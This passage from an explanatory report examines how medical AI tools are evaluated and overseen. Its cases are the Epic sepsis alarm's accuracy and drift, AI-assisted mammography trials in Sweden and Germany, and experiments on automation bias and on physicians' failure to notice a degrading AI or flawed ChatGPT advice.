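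Tufts found an AUROC of 0.62 for individual predictions, which is lower than others have found. Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions of sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues 0.84 for predictions within eight. Both groups tested locally tuned models, while Tufts used the general version. Tufts also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, which is a harder test because the patients who remain in hospital longest tend to be the sickest. So 0.62 shouldn't be read as the true value for version 2, but all three groups found that the model did worse when they scored its predictions individually.

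The difference is even clearer in the number of alerts. Tufts had about six false alerts for each true one when the researchers counted hospitalizations, and 24 when they counted predictions. In the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off so that staff aren't interrupted repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and the pause then hides later alerts that would have been useful.

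The better method depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, one result per patient is a reasonable measure. If a nurse has to go to the bedside every time, the hospital needs to know how often an individual alert is right.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also compared the same scores from 198,494 visits with three definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. American hospitals report the quality of their care under the federal definition, SEP-1, and public health officials use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

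| | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but more of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, which counts more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. The same model in the same hospitals can score 0.94 or 0.85 depending on the definition, so a salesperson or a critic could truthfully quote whichever number suited them. A hospital should therefore choose the definition that best matches the patients its staff would want to treat, and do so before it looks at the results.

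### How a hospital can check its own copy

To test the model locally, staff at Mass General Brigham first matched the inputs that Epic specified to the hospitals' own records and trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers also read 35 random records to check that their software had identified sepsis correctly.

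Running a model silently protects patients if the model is bad and keeps its alerts from influencing the labels. It can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would do better. It is also harder to arrange once a hospital relies on an alarm. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the four health systems needed the alerts for patient care.

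The next step is to choose a threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it would have flagged 21% of all visits. That is about 250 visits a day across the nine hospitals, and about 29 of those visits would have involved sepsis.

At this threshold, the alarm would give almost eight false alerts for each true one. Doctors would have recognised many of the patients with sepsis without it, so the threshold would be justified only if missing a case were considerably worse than eight false alerts.

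A threshold that looks reasonable for patients overall can work badly for some of them. Tufts used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. Among patients under 34, the model caught only 19 of 54 sepsis cases. Among those over 69, it caught 67% but wrongly flagged almost a third of the patients who did not have sepsis. It caught a similar share of cases in men and women, and across the racial groups the researchers compared.

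Wong and colleagues found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity affected the model's performance independently of how common sepsis was in each group. These checks are worth doing, but they depend on the same imperfect labels. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss will be labeled as not having it, and the model may appear to work equally well for everyone.

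### Monitoring the model and switching it off

Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of the silent trial and found no decline, but the trial lasted less than six months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. One of them was a sepsis model, which the paper does not name. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

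| Sepsis model | Before deployment | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.41 |

The slope and intercept describe how stated risks relate to observed ones on the log-odds scale:

log odds of observed risk = intercept + slope × log odds of stated risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the model's predicted risks are too extreme. If both values in the last column come from a single fit of this formula, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an observed risk of about 63%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 8%.

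Calibration had already worsened in the first six months, when the AUROC had hardly changed. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The alert threshold is a fixed score, so poor calibration changes who gets an alert even if the model still ranks patients well.

The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. More vital signs, laboratory results and notes were missing when the sepsis model calculated a score. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, but finding out which patients had developed sepsis took between three days and two weeks. Missing data are therefore a useful early warning, although an association in four models at one organisation does not prove that missing data caused the decline.

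A successful alarm can also appear to become less accurate. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis, and the alerts lead doctors to treat them early enough that only 25 develop it. The model will then appear to have overestimated their risk, even though its alerts helped reduce it. If the hospital retrains the model on these patients' records, it may learn that such patients are fairly safe, just as the pneumonia model did with asthma. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns that retraining has to allow for this feedback.

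Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. Singh argued in 2021 that hospitals need models they can easily test and turn off if they aren't useful. A hospital has to decide who can turn a model off and what result would lead them to do it, preferably before staff depend on the alerts.

More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and almost three years after its replacement came out. Some may have had good reasons, since version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at the best of the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied. But a hospital has to test the model on its own patients to know whether it is one of the better sites. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them this way.

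## Breast screening in which software decides how many radiologists read a scan

The sepsis alarm gave hospital staff more to check, but breast screening programmes mostly want software to reduce checking, because they don't have enough radiologists to read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) twice. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden tested letting software decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Their randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), included almost 106,000 women.

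Two radiologists read each scan in most organised European programmes, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually confer before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. They find cancer in about one woman in 200, so they spend nearly all their time on normal scans. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028.

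### How the trial assigned readers

The trial used a commercial system called Transpara, which its developers trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the developers also marked places in earlier mammograms where a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. The labels for Epic's first sepsis model, by contrast, did not include cases that doctors had missed.

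In the software group, reading went as follows:

1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but first read the scan without any other help.
4. If the score was 8 or more, she then switched on marks that showed where the software had found something suspicious.
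5. She cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the scan to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, her instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

When the software failed to produce a score, the scan got the standard double reading.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early, even though this risks automation bias. They hoped radiologists would recall fewer healthy women if they knew a scan was low risk, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high risk. This is reasonable if the scores are good, since the same faint shadow is less likely to be cancer in a group where cancer is very rare.

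The developers had calibrated the scores so that each would go to about a tenth of scans. In Sweden, 21% of scans scored 1 and about 7% scored 10, so a second radiologist read fewer women's scans than the calibration implied. As with the sepsis alarm, a fixed threshold selected a different share of people in a new place.

Only 172 women declined to take part. A computer assigned each participant to a group after her scan, so neither she nor the person operating the machine knew which group she would be in. The 16 radiologists knew the groups because they could see the scores, but each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. Differences in skill between radiologists were therefore unlikely to explain the results. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the software group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers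 per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all the women.

| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
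| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the software group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. But the trial combined fewer readings with the software's scores and marks, which may have helped radiologists find more cancers than a second reader would have. The result therefore doesn't show that the second reader had been useless, and a programme that dropped the second reader without providing the marks couldn't rely on it.

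Lång and colleagues broke down the software group by score in the first 80,000 women.

| Score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Most of the cancers were in the scans that the software assigned to a second radiologist. The radiologists often overruled the software. In the full trial they recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling everyone in that group would have added about 400 recalls.

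### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers found doesn't show how many were missed, because nobody investigates a woman whose scan looks normal, as with Amsterdam's unflagged applications. A detection rate can also rise because screening finds more cancers that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment.

Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due, often because the woman has found a lump. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so a procedure that found many harmless cancers but missed dangerous ones would have a high detection rate but also many interval cancers. But researchers have to wait at least two years for the count.

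Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the standard group. That is about 82 cancers against 93. This was the trial's main outcome, and the researchers had decided beforehand how to judge it:

ratio = interval cancer rate with software / interval cancer rate with standard reading = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

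The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The software procedure narrowly met the researchers' criterion for non-inferiority, which required the top of this range to be below 1.20 so that they could rule out a rise of 20% or more.

Showing non-inferiority is a stricter test than finding no significant difference. A trial of 500 women would probably find no significant difference however well or badly the software performed, because there would be almost no interval cancers. But its confidence interval would be too wide to show non-inferiority.

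The result doesn't establish that the software reduced interval cancers, because the range includes 1 and chance could easily explain the 12% fall. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, acknowledges this but still takes the trial as support for using such software. Non-inferiority also doesn't mean that the two procedures are equally safe. The 20% limit was a judgement about how much risk would be acceptable in exchange for less work, and it allowed for about one more interval cancer per 2,800 women.

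That limit is looser than it sounds, because better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If the share was the same in Sweden, and the other cancers would have appeared however the scans were read, then an 18% rise in all interval cancers would mean almost 60% more missed cancers that were visible on the scan. The trial's best estimate is a fall in interval cancers, so such a rise is unlikely, but the trial's range does not rule it out.

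Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the standard-reading group, although randomisation should have made the true numbers similar at the start. Apart from any due to chance, the 65 or so extra cancers must be ones that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or never.

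Earlier treatment may help the women in the first group, while those in the second are overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues found some evidence that many of the extra cancers mattered. Most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the software group did not have more of the least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

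This also affects how to read the trial's figures for sensitivity, which were 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the software group's sensitivity would have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%. So most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, including any that would never have caused harm. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

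This is still good evidence on whether the programme could safely remove 44% of its readings, but it comes from one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

### The German study that let radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much more varied group. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The software, made by the company Vara, tagged more than half of the scans as normal. Its "safety net" warned radiologists who were about to clear a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

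In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, so the study can't show directly whether one is enough. It can show whether software helps radiologists find cancer, but less certainly than in Sweden, because the radiologists chose when to use the software.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing which program to read a scan in. Some read the normal-tagged scans in the software's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. The software group therefore ended up with more easy scans. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis.

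They first estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the software group, given its tag and the pair of radiologists who read it. They then weighted each scan by the probability that it would have ended up in the other group. For example, if a pair used the software for 90% of their normal-tagged scans, each of those counted as 0.1, and each of the few they read without it counted as 0.9. This makes the two groups alike in their tags and readers. The correction made a large difference:

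| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The correction more than doubled the estimated benefit and changed an estimated rise in recalls to a slight fall. It may well be right, since Eisemann and colleagues got similar answers with several other methods. When they tested for an effect where there should have been none, they found a difference of only 0.8%, give or take about 11 percentage points. But no correction can allow for something that nobody recorded, such as a radiologist changing viewers because a scan looked difficult. The Swedish trial didn't need a correction, because a random number generator decided which scans would be read with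 the software.

The corrected results also provide weaker evidence about dangerous cancers. Of the extra cancers found, one per 1,000 women, about 60% were early cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. PRAIM makes it more believable that the Swedish finding on detection holds elsewhere, but it adds little on safety because it had no results on interval cancers when it was published.

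### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

In both studies the software was usually right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

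| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't include ratings made without a suggestion, so some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may come from the right ones helping. A mistaken rating on a scale also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

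In the Swedish procedure, a low score might lead the only reader to overlook a cancer, and a newer experiment comes closer to testing that danger. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

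These results are compatible with a trial in which radiologists found more cancers with the software, because the experiments measure how people do when the software is wrong, while the trial measures how they do overall, and the software was seldom wrong. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 cancers without the software. With it, she finds 80% of the cancers it flags and only 40% of those it doesn't. If it flags 90, she finds 72 of those and four of the other ten, for a total of 76. That is six more than she finds without the software, even though she would have found seven of the ten unflagged cancers without it. If the software flagged fewer than 75, she would do better without it.

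So the trial's good result means that any harm from automation bias was smaller than the benefit, with that software and at that rate of error. Its radiologists may still have been prone to the bias. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker because it comes from small or non-randomised studies, which is fair for judging how often patients are harmed. The experiments are still a good reason to expect problems if the software gets worse.

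The procedure may also have limited the bias. Swedish radiologists read each scan before turning on the marks, and the German safety net appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan to be normal. Neither safeguard helps much with the low scores, which Swedish radiologists saw before they looked at the scan. German radiologists saw 2,233 of the safety net's warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Without follow-up, nobody knows how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that it could also help to show users how probable each suggestion is and to make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead people to rely on the software too much over time.

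### Letting the software clear scans alone

Most of the remaining work in the Swedish trial was reading scans that almost never showed cancer. Some researchers propose letting software clear such scans by itself, and the trial's figures are good evidence for doing so. In the first 80,000 women, scans that scored 1 to 7 took up about two thirds of the software group's readings. At Lång and colleagues' assumed rate of 50 scans an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on these scans for each cancer they found. They spent about half an hour per cancer on scans that scored 10, even with two readers. Radiologists also recalled 259 women with low scores, and 253 of them did not have breast cancer.

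If no one had read those scans, the programme would have missed six more cancers among 40,000 women, or 0.15 per 1,000. Even if all six had become interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would have risen from about 1.55 to 1.70 per 1,000, still slightly below the 1.76 with standard double reading. Eisemann and colleagues did a similar calculation for Germany. If the software alone had cleared every scan it tagged as normal, radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans and recalled 15% fewer women than without the software. They would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers they found in the software group.

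Spanish researchers led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested the idea in a trial published in March 2026. They applied both procedures to the same women's scans, so radiologists also read every scan in the usual way. In the software procedure, radiologists read only about a third of the scans, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. This procedure found 15% more cancers but also recalled almost 15% more women. All those recalls came from scans that radiologists still read, with the software's help, so clearing the easy scans doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. The researchers concluded that the approach is feasible.

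*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work from 2015 to 2025, supports software as a second reader but says that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace the radiologist. The Spanish trial is newer, but its detection and recall rates don't establish how many cancers are missed. The possible harm is also too small for an ordinary trial to measure. Reliably detecting a rise from 1.55 to 1.70 interval cancers per 1,000 would take more than a million women in each group.

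One reason to keep a human reader is responsibility. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established medical and legal requirements, while the law on software that reads alone is uncertain. Lawmakers could remove that practical obstacle. But a radiologist who spends a minute on a scan, knowing that the software rates it as safe, may be responsible only in name.

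Radiologists also notice things the software's label leaves out. In the Swedish trial, they recalled five women whose enlarged lymph nodes turned out to be a sign of lymphoma, a different cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, when a single radiologist read the scan, about a quarter of recalls were made because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump. A screening programme could send every woman with symptoms to a radiologist whatever her score, but it can't write a rule for every unusual scan.

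Public acceptance is harder to judge. Only 0.2% of the Swedish women opted out, but at least one radiologist was going to read every scan, so the figure doesn't show how many women would agree to screening in which no radiologist reads their scan.

Equipment and software also change. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates an average AUROC of about 0.89 for software reading alone, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A software update can change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions of Transpara in Norway and found that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the improvement was in cancers that radiologists were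 already finding. The Swedish researchers are keeping their mammograms so that they can test new versions against the known outcomes. This is a sensible way to check updates, but it can't show how the software will perform on images from new X-ray machines.

The remaining reader would be most useful if the software got worse. Suppose a new machine made the software give low scores to a fifth of all cancers. In a group the size of the first 40,000 women, that would be about 50 cancers. Even if the low scores misled radiologists so badly that they found only 39% of these, they would find about 19 instead of six, and anyone keeping count would see that something was wrong. If radiologists read only a random tenth of the low-risk scans, they would find about two instead of one or none, which could easily be chance. If they read none, the programme would have to wait for interval cancers to reveal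 the problem, and some of those would take up to two years to appear.

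## Physicians tested with an AI that became unreliable

Whether a radiologist can make up for failing software depends on how people behave when a model they rely on gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 German-speaking physicians, who listened to recorded heartbeats while an AI system advised them. Over 40 recordings, the researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to zero. Afterwards, only six physicians mentioned that it had become less reliable.

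The physicians had to classify each recording as normal or abnormal. Half the recordings in each set of ten were abnormal. The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they saw the sound drawn as two kinds of graph. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time when its developers validated it, but the researchers had edited the AI's answers by hand to control how many were wrong.

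| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Normal hearts it called abnormal | Abnormal hearts it called normal | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 | 1 | above 60% |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 | 2 | above 50% |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. The physicians still followed the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time. Anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by answering the opposite.

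Half the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before the machine's answer can influence them. It also let Schlicker and colleagues measure how accurate these physicians were without help. Their unassisted accuracy did not change significantly over the 40 recordings. From the eleventh recording on, physicians using the AI were less accurate than this group was unassisted. In the last set, every time a physician changed an answer to match the AI, the original answer was right and the new one was wrong.

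Physicians who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer got 52.1% of the last ten right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help. With 24 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But it gives no sign that judging first helps, which is discouraging for the Swedish screening procedure, where radiologists read each scan before switching on the software's marks.

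The physicians seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than trust in the AI, which fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made physicians question their own hearing. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 of the 48 physicians said it had become less reliable.

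The experiment was artificial in several ways. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine patients or look at other test results. The AI always got worse in the same order, and much faster than a real system probably would. The last set combined wrong answers with mismatched graphs, so their effects can't be separated. On the other hand, the physicians worked in a quiet room without other patients waiting.

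### Why the decline was hard to notice

The physicians did not find out which answers were right, so their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. With only two possible answers, she and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten cases | How often the physician is right when they disagree |
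|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, a physician sees one or two more disagreements in ten cases, which could easily be chance. Yet she should now trust her own judgment when they disagree, whereas at 90% she should have deferred to the AI. Deferring was reasonable at the start, and the physicians had little evidence of when it stopped being reasonable.

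A hospital that counted disagreements over 1,000 cases would see them rise from about 300 to 450, which chance could not explain. This supports Schlicker and colleagues' proposal that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, since they can track a system across many patients. The researchers also want AI systems to show how uncertain each answer is, and whoever sets up human oversight to decide beforehand what counts as success. They suggest two possible standards, that the physician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the physician alone. The physicians missed the first standard while the AI was good, and missed the second once it got worse.

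### When a reviewer improves on the model

Whether a reviewer beats the model alone depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she changes to something wrong. Then:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first part counts the correct outputs that she leaves alone and the second counts the errors that she fixes. Without her, accuracy would be *a*. She therefore helps only if the errors she fixes outnumber the correct outputs she spoils:

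(1 − *a*)*d* > *aw*, or *d* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is 9 for a model that is correct 90% of the time and 99 for one that is correct 99% of the time. So a reviewer of the better model has to be 99 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one.

A reviewer with the same skill can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the model is right. For example, she might correct 60% of a model's errors and spoil 5% of its correct outputs, a ratio of 12. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, she fixes 60 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. If the model gets 990 right, she fixes six of the ten errors and spoils about 50 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 94.7%.

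The heart-sound results fit this condition. In the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians scored 81.5%. To score that, they must have spoiled between 9.5% of the AI's correct answers, if they corrected none of its errors, and about 21%, if they corrected all of them. In the last ten, where the AI was always wrong, they corrected 58% of its errors. If they corrected errors at the same rate at the start, they spoiled about 16% of the correct answers, so their correction rate was 3.6 times their spoiling rate. A reviewer with that ratio can improve only a model that is right less than about 78% of the time, and these physicians did improve on the AI when it was right 60% and 50% of the time.

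Automation bias, which Sánchez traces to research on aviation, lowers *d* because people accept wrong outputs. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than a person's, raises *w*. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore not help. If they change twice as many wrong outputs and twice as many right ones, the ratio stays the same.

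The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. If leaving an error in place does *k* times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the reviewer helps when *k* × *d* / *w* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). The reviewer with a ratio of 12 would then help even with the 99% model if missing an error were more than 8.25 times as bad as spoiling a correct output. A missed heart defect might well be that much worse than an unnecessary ultrasound scan.

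She can also help if she reviews fewer cases. Suppose the 99% model marks 50 of 1,000 cases as uncertain, and eight of its ten errors are among them. If she reviews only those 50, she corrects about five errors and makes about two correct outputs wrong, so the total falls from ten errors to about seven. This works only if the model is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. She would not see errors the model makes with high confidence, such as when an image classifier is 99% sure that a panda is a gibbon.

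### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

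*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor by the same group that updates automatically as new studies appear, found similar results with more recent AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. Only 171 results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Part of that shortfall may come from the method. Picking the higher of two measured scores tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, especially when the scores are close, and a hospital may not know beforehand which will score higher. The results also differ far more between studies than chance can explain, so the average is a poor guide to any single use.

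The split in the 2024 results matters more here than the average. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that combining people with AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better. This is roughly what the condition above predicts. When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who replaces the model's answer with her own has *d* equal to her accuracy and *w* equal to her error rate, so she beats the model only if she is more accurate than it is. To improve on a model that is more accurate than she is, she has to know which of its answers to keep.

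People might learn that if somebody told them how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds somewhat better results in experiments that gave participants this feedback. When the AI's answers came with explanations, people working with the AI did better than the better of the two alone if they got feedback, and worse if they did not. This may be partly why explanations did so little for people looking for unknown shortcuts. The pattern is tentative, because the experiments differed in other ways too. In medicine, feedback can be slow, as it is with sepsis and interval cancers.

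*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) shows people wrongly rejecting a good model's verdicts in lie detection. The study asked 373 members of the public to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. Some participants were told that the AI was right 89% of the time and others 54%, and its verdicts matched those figures.

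With the better AI, participants reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. With the worse AI, they reached 0.57, which was not significantly different from the 0.54 it reached alone. The formula doesn't apply directly to an AUROC, but it does apply to an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe. In that experiment, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

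Participants moved the better AI's verdicts of "lie" an average of 17 points towards truth on a 100-point scale, but moved its verdicts of "truthful" only about three points towards lie. They also moved further from accusations that the AI made with high confidence. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as aversion to confident accusations, and people may be reluctant to call somebody a liar. But the pattern could be partly arithmetic, because a person who ignored the AI and rated every account as probably true would also end up furthest from its most confident accusations.

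This makes it hard to predict what a reviewer will do. The same people can accept a machine's judgment about a heart murmur and reject one about whether someone is lying, and both decisions may be wrong.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Doctors can often choose when to consult a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text, and can ask it about anything. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to test what happens when the advice is wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors that trained doctors should have been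 able to spot into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Blinded physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the group with sound advice and 73.3% for the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

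The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from physicians missing good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. It also had no group without the training, so it couldn't measure whether training reduced the damage, but 20 hours of training did not prevent a large drop.

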